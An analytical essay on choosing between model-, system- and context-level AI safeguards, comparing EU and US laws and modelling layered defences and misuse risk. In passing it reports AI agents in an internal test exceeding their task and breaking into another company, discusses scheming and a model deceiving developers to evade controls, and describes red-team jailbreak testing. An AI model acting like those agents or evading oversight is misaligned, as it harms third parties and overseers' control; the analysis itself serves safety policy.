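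DeepMind argues that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by scheming. It then uses tests to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers challenged the first claim by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth. In both cases, people with access to important systems made a mistake, and ordinary checks failed.

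The Hugging Face incident, which happened after the review, gives some support to this criticism. OpenAI's agents caused an outage, set off alerts and discussed their plans on a message board, yet they still broke into another company. The damage was probably far below the review's threshold for severe harm of at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the incident shows that conspicuous agents can do harm when nobody acts on the warnings.

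## How laws in Europe and the United States divide the duties

Companies chose most of the safeguards described so far, including OpenAI's new limits on its own tests. To require a safeguard, a legislature must decide when the law applies (the trigger), who must act (the duty-holder) and whether the measure changes the model, the system or the deployment context.

Computing power is a popular trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. A capability trigger, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, is more directly related to the danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. Other laws depend on what people use the AI for, or on the size of the company, which a regulator can check in its accounts.

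What triggers a law does not determine who must comply or where the measure applies. The European Union's AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its use, but many of the resulting duties fall on the company that develops the software, not on the employer who uses it. One of these duties is to train the software on data that meets quality criteria, which is a model-level measure. In the American policy on DNA screening, federal research funding triggers the requirement and the funded researchers must comply, but the check takes place at the DNA supplier.

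### Separate rules for models and systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Under the Act, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is usually a deployer.

An AI agent falls under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. The European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface, though the exact relation between the two terms is still evolving. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the older terms are hard to apply to large language models. The distinction matters because laws like the AI Act give model providers and system providers different obligations.

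A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. In practice, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. Training a model with seven billion weights on two trillion tokens would therefore take about 8.4 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold.

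The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The copyright policy may keep some works out of the training data, but the other duties require providers to share information, not to change the model. Providers of open-source models whose weights and architecture are public are exempt from the documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

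Systemic risk means large-scale harm that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times the figure in the example. This threshold is under review. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities.

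Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Act lets the provider choose whether to retrain the model, add filters or take other measures.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the European law. According to METR, companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. A provider that doesn't follow the code or a European standard has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

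The high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas they cover, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. The rules also cover AI used for safety in regulated products such as medical devices. If a provider itself judges that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, most of the rules do not apply, but the provider must document that judgement and register the system.

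Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) objects that the deployers' duties are mostly procedural. A small recruitment platform and a multinational with in-house lawyers may use the same tool under the same risk classification, although the platform is far less able to notice biased results.

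Terren also describes the Act as focused mainly on the properties of models, which gives too little weight to the high-risk rules. But his point about the capacity of deployers still holds, and the 2026 amendments widened the gap slightly. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The amended version requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, and expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

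Finally, the Act prohibits some practices altogether, such as social scoring and, since December 2026, certain systems that make sexual images.

| Part of the AI Act | Trigger | Main duty-holder | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Purpose or use | Provider and deployer | February 2025; sexual images, December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Generality, with computing power as a guide | Model provider | August 2025 |
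| Models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed from computing power | Model provider | August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | Use | System provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Role in the product | System provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

### Who has to tell whom

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a model lacks information about its use. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring model providers to give information about the model to the companies that know how it will be used. The provider's documentation must let system builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. The required contents, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, start with the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the provider's rules on acceptable use. The builder of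 a high-risk system must in turn give instructions to the deployer.

The European Union's 2026 amending regulation strengthened one part of this chain. Suppose a company sells a tool for sorting documents, and a software firm turns it into a product that ranks job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the regulation, the original company must give the firm the relevant technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the tool. The original company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system.

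Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access to give. The rule exempts suppliers of most open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work when the provider has downloaded the model's weights from a public website.

Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the system's provider, which must report it to the authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk report such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. But the Act does not appear to require a system's provider to tell the model's developer about an incident, so the developer may find out only if their contract requires it. These reports also do not cover ordinary use. A developer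 may learn from them that a system failed in a school, but not how many other schools use it or what the pupils ask.

Reports on high-risk systems are very unlikely to begin before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU delayed. Until they apply, no system legally falls into the category.

### The EU's enforcement record

European lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some countries had still not appointed those authorities when the ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. There is therefore little evidence so far about whether companies comply with the Act or whether it has made anyone safer.

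The delay may last longer for some products than the new dates suggest. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling units of that system afterwards without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A provider could therefore save money by leaving an old product unchanged, even when an improved version would be safer.

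The amendments also changed who enforces the rules, but not what triggers the substantive duties. The AI Office now supervises AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It would supervise ChatGPT, for instance, while a national authority would usually supervise a start-up's tutoring app built on the same OpenAI model. Exceptions include medical devices and critical infrastructure.

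The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and require a company to keep documents. To make a company cooperate, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The office has to publish its decisions against companies, so outsiders will eventually be able to see how often it uses these powers.

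### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a model-based bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Most of its duties fell on developers, with some on companies that rent out computing power. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Developers would also have faced a form of liability connected with harms such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, in Lawfare).

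Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used for critical decisions. In his view, the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it".

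His objection about size identifies a real gap, but a legislature can close it by adding a second trigger. California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, a web page that defends the bill, argues that California should have passed it and widened it later. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill placed its duties on the model's developer. A person using a large model to plan a dinner would have had no duties under the bill.

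Supporters answered the objection about deployment by arguing that some dangers need attention before anyone deploys a model. California Compute quotes an open letter from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of leading AI companies. The signers thought it was feasible for companies to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harm and to add reasonable safeguards.

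The attack on Hugging Face later gave them an example, since it came from an internal test. A law that applied only when someone used AI for a listed high-risk purpose would not have covered it. SB 1047 might not have prevented it either, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not recognise in time that it should.

Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. Afterward, he asked researchers including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University to help design a new approach.

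### What SB 53 requires instead

Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, one year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds a revenue test. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have further duties.

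The main duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risk and protects its model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

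The company, rather than the state, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it could satisfy the law with measures at the model or system level. It can weaken its framework without permission, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding until the company revises them. The penalty for breaking them is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a developer of this size.

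In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, all twelve companies in METR's comparison of company policies had published some protections against misuse of their models. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions under which they would halt development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, though it is unclear whether they had trained models large enough for the law to cover. The comparison does not show whether companies kept their promises. California's emergency services office is due to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incident reports in 2027.

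SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Several kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and there was little sign that the agents meant to deceive people, so the duty may not have applied.

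New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also applies to large frontier developers. It requires them to publish their safety protocols and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

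### Rules for the government's own uses

The American federal government regulates its own agencies' AI according to how they use it. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to give extra scrutiny to "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This applies regardless of the model's size. An agency could use a language model to summarise public comments with few extra requirements, but would need a full assessment before using the same model to help decide who receives disability benefits.

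For high-impact uses, the agency itself must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal where appropriate. If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop it or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. The agency knows the purpose of the use and the people affected, so it can judge risks that the developer can't see. But it is also assessing its own work, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

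### A hospital model and an internal model

Two examples show what each trigger leaves out. In one, a small company sells hospitals a model that predicts which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the other, a developer uses a highly capable model only internally, to write code and run experiments.

| Trigger | Sepsis model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
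| Computing power | Does not apply | Applies if the law covers models before release |
| Dangerous capability | Does not apply | Applies once someone has tested for it |
| Use | Applies if the law lists medical uses | Does not apply unless the law lists AI research |
| Company size | Does not apply to a small seller | Applies to a large developer |

Even with 100 million weights and ten billion tokens of training data, the sepsis model would take only about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. California's threshold is about 17 million times higher. The model also has none of the capabilities that companies track in their safety policies, such as the ability to help make weapons. It could still harm patients by missing sepsis in groups that were rare in its training data, or by raising so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

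Under a purely model-based law, nobody would have to check whether the training data represents the hospital's patients, tell doctors about the model's limits, keep a person in charge or report missed cases. SB 53 would not require any of this even if a giant technology firm sold the model, because the framework the law requires has to address catastrophes, not individual misdiagnoses.

The EU's use-based rules fit this case much better. If the sepsis model is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, its provider will owe all the duties for high-risk systems, and the hospital will owe those of a deployer. These duties begin in August 2028, though medical-device law already applies. The Commission can limit some AI Act requirements for such products where other EU law gives equal or better protection. In the United States, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would have to follow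 the federal guidance on high-impact uses, but a private hospital would not.

For the internal model, the results are nearly the reverse. Writing code and running experiments are not among the EU's high-risk uses. The definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If a model with systemic risk reaches the market, its provider must also deal with risks from its development. But a prototype that stays inside the company seems to fall outside these duties. A purely use-based law would not require capability tests, protection of the weights, monitoring of agents or incident reports either.

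A company-based law could apply to every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, without having to identify the dangerous model in advance. It could require each developer to secure its networks, investigate warnings and protect employees who report problems. Such a law would suit the Hugging Face case because OpenAI would have had the same duties whichever of its models the agents ran on.

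Which companies such a law covered would still depend on how it measured size. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model above California's computing threshold while staying below the $500 million revenue test. Under SB 53, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on the model either. A test based on research spending would cover this company, but it could still miss a small team that modifies a powerful open-weight model at low cost.

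## What the cases show about choosing a level

California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models both require developers to act, but let them choose between retraining a model and putting filters around it. The right choice depends on the threat, and the threats in the earlier sections differ in five relevant ways.

| Threat | Where it comes from | Does the harm show in the output? | Who holds the deciding fact | What still works if the weights are public | Cost of a false alarm |
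|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fraudsters | Rarely, because the email looks ordinary | The mail provider, which can check the sender and the link | Mail filters, password managers | Small each time, but honest emails vastly outnumber malicious ones |
| Biological weapons | Individuals or small groups | Often, when the request is detailed | The AI provider for a request, the DNA supplier for an order | DNA screening and, in part, filtered training data | A delay or refusal for a legitimate researcher |
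| Sexual images of children | Users | Yes, unless the person's age is unclear | The AI provider | Matching of known images, prosecution | Very small |
| Intimate images of adults | Users | The nudity shows, but the lack of consent does not | The person depicted | Removal by platforms, prosecution | Loss of a lawful picture |
| Worsening mental distress | Long conversations, with no attacker | Often only over many conversations | The provider, the family and clinicians each hold part of it | Help from family, clinicians and crisis lines | Small for a hotline number, large for a police visit |
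| Attacks on software | Intruders | Rarely, because defenders send the same requests | The owner of the software or network | Patches, network defences | Loss of a useful tool for a defender |
| Agents that exceed their task | The AI system | Yes, in the agent's actions | Whoever runs the agent and keeps its records | Network isolation, the target's own defences | An interrupted test or task |
| Missed sepsis in a hospital | Errors, with no attacker | Only by comparison with the patient | The hospital | Local testing, clinical supervision | Needless checks, and nurses who stop responding |

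A model can decide alone only when the request or the output contains enough information to decide, as with a sexual image of a child. In other cases, the decision may depend on consent, authorisation or what a linked page contains, which someone outside the AI company knows. That person can't always act on this knowledge in time. A woman knows that she did not consent to an image of her, but she usually learns of the image only after someone has published it.

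System-level safeguards are almost absent from the open-weights column, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave those safeguards out, and a fraudster has no reason to keep a filter. Agents are a partial exception. A company that runs an open model as an agent has its own reason to isolate it, because the company doesn't want it to attack strangers.

These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample of AI harms, so counting the rows can't show how often each level is the right one.

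### Six questions for a policymaker

Someone choosing a measure can work through these questions:

1. What is the harm, and by which steps does it come about?
2. Which of those steps is hardest to replace?
3. Who can recognise that step when it happens?
4. Who can act on it most cheaply?
5. What happens if the attacker switches to another model?
6. How soon can the measure work?

The order saves effort, because there is no point in pricing a filter for a step that an attacker can skip.

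The description of the harm has to be specific enough to break into steps that someone could prevent or at least notice. "Misuse of AI in biology" is too broad for this, but "a novice orders DNA, assembles a virus and grows it" contains three such steps.

People who misuse AI can replace some of the things they rely on but not others. A fraudster who loses access to a chatbot can write the email himself, but he still needs the victim's password or payment. A nudification website can move to another country, but it still needs visitors. Accidents are easier to prevent in this respect, because nobody is trying to get around the safeguards. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases of sepsis, for example, can correct the training data, change the alarm threshold or add a second check.

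Sometimes nobody can recognise the harmful step as it happens. A provider can refuse the whole category of requests, as many do with nude images, or obtain the missing information, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes to do through identity checks.

Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models, so an attacker refused by one provider may do better with another. Open models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, widen the choice. A safeguard at one company may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, while a check at a bank or a DNA supplier works whichever model the attacker used.

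Measures also differ in how quickly they take effect. A company can update a filter within days, but retraining a model takes longer and a new law may take years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after release than on experimental ways of removing a capability, because they can implement and assess those safeguards more reliably.

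Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Starting with measures that are quick to reverse can ease the dilemma. A provider can lift a useless account limit the next day, but a licensing regime is harder to undo because it soon has staff, fees and companies that have paid to comply.

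The questions also apply to threats outside the table. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss disinformation, where even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist. They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. The propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing himself.

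The steps here are to write the text, frame it, obtain accounts and reach an audience. The text is easy to replace, unlike the audience. The social network can see which accounts behave like bots and already runs software to detect them, regardless of which model wrote the posts. This suggests intervening in the deployment context. But detecting bots would do little about a real person with a large following, so the policymaker would have to return to the first question for that version of the threat.

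### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent or reduce a harm most cheaply. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, economists try to assign liability to that party so that the law discourages harm without discouraging useful products. Cato gives the example of a brokerage that uses a general-purpose AI model. The brokerage has a compliance team and knows securities law, so it can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer.

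Others reach the opposite conclusion about AI in general. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses of overall welfare tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, which would be a reason to give them more liability. The two views are compatible if the answer depends on the type of harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that companies compensate people for certain physical injuries through a scheme modelled on workers' compensation, but he reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI.

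Whether anyone intends the harm also affects which level to choose. A reader commenting on *Principles for product liability with application to AI* points out that changing a design once can spare every user from having to be careful all the time. If ten million people each spent a minute a week checking for the same error, they would spend about 167,000 hours a week in total, and a developer could probably fix the error with much less work. The reader argues that malice is different because a malicious user can respond to the new design, and because refraining from malice takes that user no effort.

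This is a good argument for holding malicious users responsible, but it doesn't show where to put a safeguard. A person who wants to start an epidemic won't refrain just because refraining is easy, so the useful comparison is between the parties who are willing to prevent the harm.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would hold the operator of a car park that reads number plates automatically responsible for the loss if a driver uses a fake plate. But if software keeps learning from its users and someone feeds it biased data, the paper favours joint liability for the developer and the deployer, since both can reduce the risk. Developers would escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about what went into the system, because otherwise the deployer would be liable for a danger it couldn't see.

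A comparison of which level is cheapest has to count the costs to everyone, not only to whoever runs the safeguard. In an invented example, a provider could add a filter against a certain fraud for $2 million a year. The filter would refuse enough honest requests to cost customers $6 million, and would still let through $1 million of fraud, for a total of $9 million. Banks could instead check suspicious payments for $4 million a year, with $1 million in delays for customers and $2 million of remaining fraud, for a total of $7 million. The bank checks cost society less, even though they cost twice as much to run.

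The people who bear the burden of a measure may also gain nothing from the technology that made the measure necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour defences outside the model, concede that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For instance, any photograph might now be AI-generated, so everyone has to find new ways to judge whether to believe one. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden because they profit from the beneficial uses, but say that no legal tool exists to make them do so. They do see an easy first step in requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

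The least-cost avoider can change as the technology does. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a theoretical model in which either developers or the businesses operating their systems pay for false outputs, and finds that the best rule may vary over time. Making operators liable can be desirable only if it induces them to monitor the system, so a law that charges a small business for errors it can't detect changes who pays for the harm without preventing it.

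### What each layer adds

Policymakers rarely have to choose a single measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers of defence without saying how much protection each layer adds. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of the probabilities that it gets past each one.

Suppose 20% of misuse attempts get past the model's trained refusals, 10% get past the system's filters, and 50% get past the defences in the deployment context. If the layers are independent, 1% of attempts succeed (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5). The context layer is the weakest because it misses half of what reaches it, but removing it would double the success rate to 2%.

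If the attacker downloads the weights and runs the model at home, the system layer no longer applies, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of attempts succeed. That figure assumes the trained refusals survive. If the attacker removes them through further training, only the context layer is left and half of all attempts succeed.

Layers can also fail together. Suppose that in 5% of attempts a single trick, such as disguising the request, defeats both the refusals and the filters, and that the layers are otherwise independent. Then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.45% of attempts succeed, more than three times as many as before. Part of the increase occurs because the trick adds to the other failures of the refusals and filters, making each slightly weaker on its own. If the refusals still missed 20% of attempts in total and the filters 10%, about 2.9% would succeed.

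The shared failure also changes which improvement helps more. If the layers were independent, halving the filters' failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would have cut successful attempts from 1% to 0.5%, while reducing the context layer's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.4 would have cut them only to 0.8%. With the shared trick, better filters lower the rate from 3.45% to about 3.0%, while the better context layer lowers it to about 2.8%. Better filters help less in this case because they still don't stop the trick, which defeats both the model and the filters.

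Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point with an extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, ten times the risk from a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. They conclude that researchers should often prioritize a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others. They compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI and tentatively found that many share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible joint failures but doesn't measure how often they occur.

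Experiments with software suggest that failures are rarely independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. In a newer study, Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models. Different models also tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five solutions improved results less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. That study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured errors in code rather than failures of safeguards.

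A trained refusal and a text filter are likely to fail in the same cases because both react to the wording of a conversation. A DNA supplier checks a sequence and a delivery address, so a clever prompt doesn't help the attacker get past it. This is a reason to spread measures over different levels, but a measure's level doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the others. Two controls in a deployment context may rely on the same identity database, so one stolen password could defeat both.

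Developers can look for such links by testing. *Frontier Mitigations* recommends testing safeguards separately and then together. Separate tests show where each safeguard is weak, and combined tests can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works correctly alone. However, few tests include the deployment context, because an AI company can't easily stage a test attack on a bank or hospital it doesn't run.

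### From red-team hours to expected damage

A success rate per attempt doesn't account for persistence. With a 1% chance each time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The overall risk therefore also depends on how long each attempt takes and how long the person will keep trying.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a way to estimate this. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and who must show that the safeguards keep the risk below a set threshold. They define an "attempt" as a novice spending more than two weeks on one route to the harm.

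Experts first write a set of requests that a novice on this route would need to make. A red team of skilled, well-paid testers then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled for a given number of hours spent evading safeguards.

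The developer needs to handle account bans separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. It leaves the testers' accounts open but adds hours to their score each time the system would have banned one. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

To turn these hours into a risk, the developer uses a formula for the expected damage in a year:

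R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) because work that took ten weeks with the unprotected assistant now also requires time to evade the safeguards, and some attackers give up before they finish.

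In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Half of the attackers give up after ten weeks and half after 30. The red team's results imply that for every week of useful work, an attacker has to spend two more weeks getting round the safeguards. Someone who persists for 30 weeks therefore gets only ten weeks of useful work done.

| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected damage per year |
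|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | $50 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 6% | $400 million |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | $100 million |

Safeguards reduce the expected damage the assistant adds from $350 million to $50 million a year. The developer can release the version with safeguards if its threshold for added damage is $60 million.

The formula uses the number of attempts, not the number of users, so a million more customers who plan holidays and write essays don't raise the estimate by themselves. They can still raise the risk indirectly, because some may discover a jailbreak for fun and publish it, and an attacker can then use it.

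For this reason Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. The developer would have to correct the deployment, if necessary by restricting access, within a month of learning that the risk was heading past the threshold. In their simulation of a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still need time to do the work. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and a real developer would have to work out its own.

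The method doesn't suit every threat in the table. It works better against biological weapons than against fake nude images, because an attacker who can do serious harm with one or two requests needs to evade the safeguards only briefly, and a month is far too long to respond.

Measures in the deployment context fit the same formula, although the example safety case leaves them out. Better hospital preparation lowers *D*, and DNA screening lowers *p*(*t*) whether or not the attacker has AI. If preparation halved the damage from each success, the expected damage with the protected assistant would fall from $100 million to $50 million. If a jailbreak then defeated every safeguard, it would rise to $200 million instead of $400 million.

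Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows how many people will attempt a rare crime next year, and if the true number is ten times the experts' guess, the damage will also be ten times the estimate. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total damage. In the example, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution to one seventh, and that fraction doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage per success. A company can therefore have good reason to prefer one safeguard to another but only weak grounds for claiming that either makes its product safe enough.

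### Whether any level is worthless

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe says it is unhelpful to rule out a whole level in advance. The cases support this view, because interventions at each level can help against some threats. Filtering training data made it harder to teach a model about biological threats, blocking image editing stopped a common form of abuse on Grok, and screening DNA orders gives suppliers a chance to catch an attacker who uses no AI.

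Some measures do nothing against some threats. A provider's filter can't stop a fraudster who runs a model on their own computer. Checking images against a database of known ones won't catch a newly generated image. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons won't help a hospital whose software fails to detect sepsis.

Some measures do more harm than good. A model that refuses too readily may turn away a patient with a medical question or a defender who needs to understand an attack. *Frontier Mitigations* describes this as a possible result of trying to patch each new jailbreak.

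A safeguard can also push misuse elsewhere. Suppose a provider blocks 900 of 1,000 malicious requests, but 720 of those blocked then succeed on another company's model. The provider can truthfully report that it stopped 90%, but 820 requests still succeed overall, a reduction of only 18%. If the first company monitors its accounts and the second doesn't, investigators also lose track of most of the attackers. These numbers are invented, and the true rate of switching is hard to measure because no company sees the whole market.

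False confidence is another danger. If a bank installs AI software that stops half of all frauds and then dismisses the staff who had been stopping 90%, it has made its customers less safe. The software would have helped if the bank had kept the staff.

To set a budget, a regulator needs to know how much harm the next dollar spent on each measure would prevent, not just that the measure has some value. Suppose the regulator can spend $3 million on a model-level measure that prevents 30 incidents, or $1 million on a context-level measure that prevents 20. The context-level measure prevents twice as many incidents per dollar, so the regulator should fund it first. But if a second million spent on it would prevent only five more incidents, the next money should go to the model-level measure, which prevents ten per million.

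The gain from improving a layer also depends on which other safeguards are in place. In the layered example with independent failures, cutting the context layer's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents 20 successful attacks in every 10,000 attempts. If the attackers run downloaded weights, the same improvement prevents 200. A government that expects capable open models soon should therefore value mail filters, patches and DNA screening more highly than it would based on today's losses alone.

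### Model first or context first

One argument for starting with the model is that a few companies train the most capable models, while millions of organisations would otherwise have to defend themselves. A change to the weights reaches every product built on them, including those whose operators know nothing about safety. It also takes effect before any harm occurs, which matters most for irreversible disasters.

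The case for intervening at the model level is strongest when the model lacks a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as a core argument against heightened safeguards. If tests show that a model can't provide the help an attacker would need, nobody has to detect the attacker's requests for it. Intervening in the model also helps when the AI system itself may be the source of the threat, because an agent firmly disposed to stay within its task is safer on any network, including a poorly secured one.

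Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has three main difficulties. Much of that knowledge is also useful, so removing it makes the model worse at medicine or computer security. *Frontier Mitigations* warns that a model may also reconstruct the removed knowledge by combining harmless facts or reading a document that the user supplies. Finally, tests showing that a model can't do something dangerous go out of date when someone gives the model better tools.

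Starting with the deployment context gives a defence that doesn't depend on any AI company's cooperation. It works against open models, foreign models and people who use no model. It can use the facts that decide whether an act is harmful, such as who sent an email or whether an owner has authorised a scan. Many of these measures would be worth paying for even if the forecast about AI turned out to be wrong, because patches also stop human intruders, and better ventilation or vaccine production would help in a natural epidemic.

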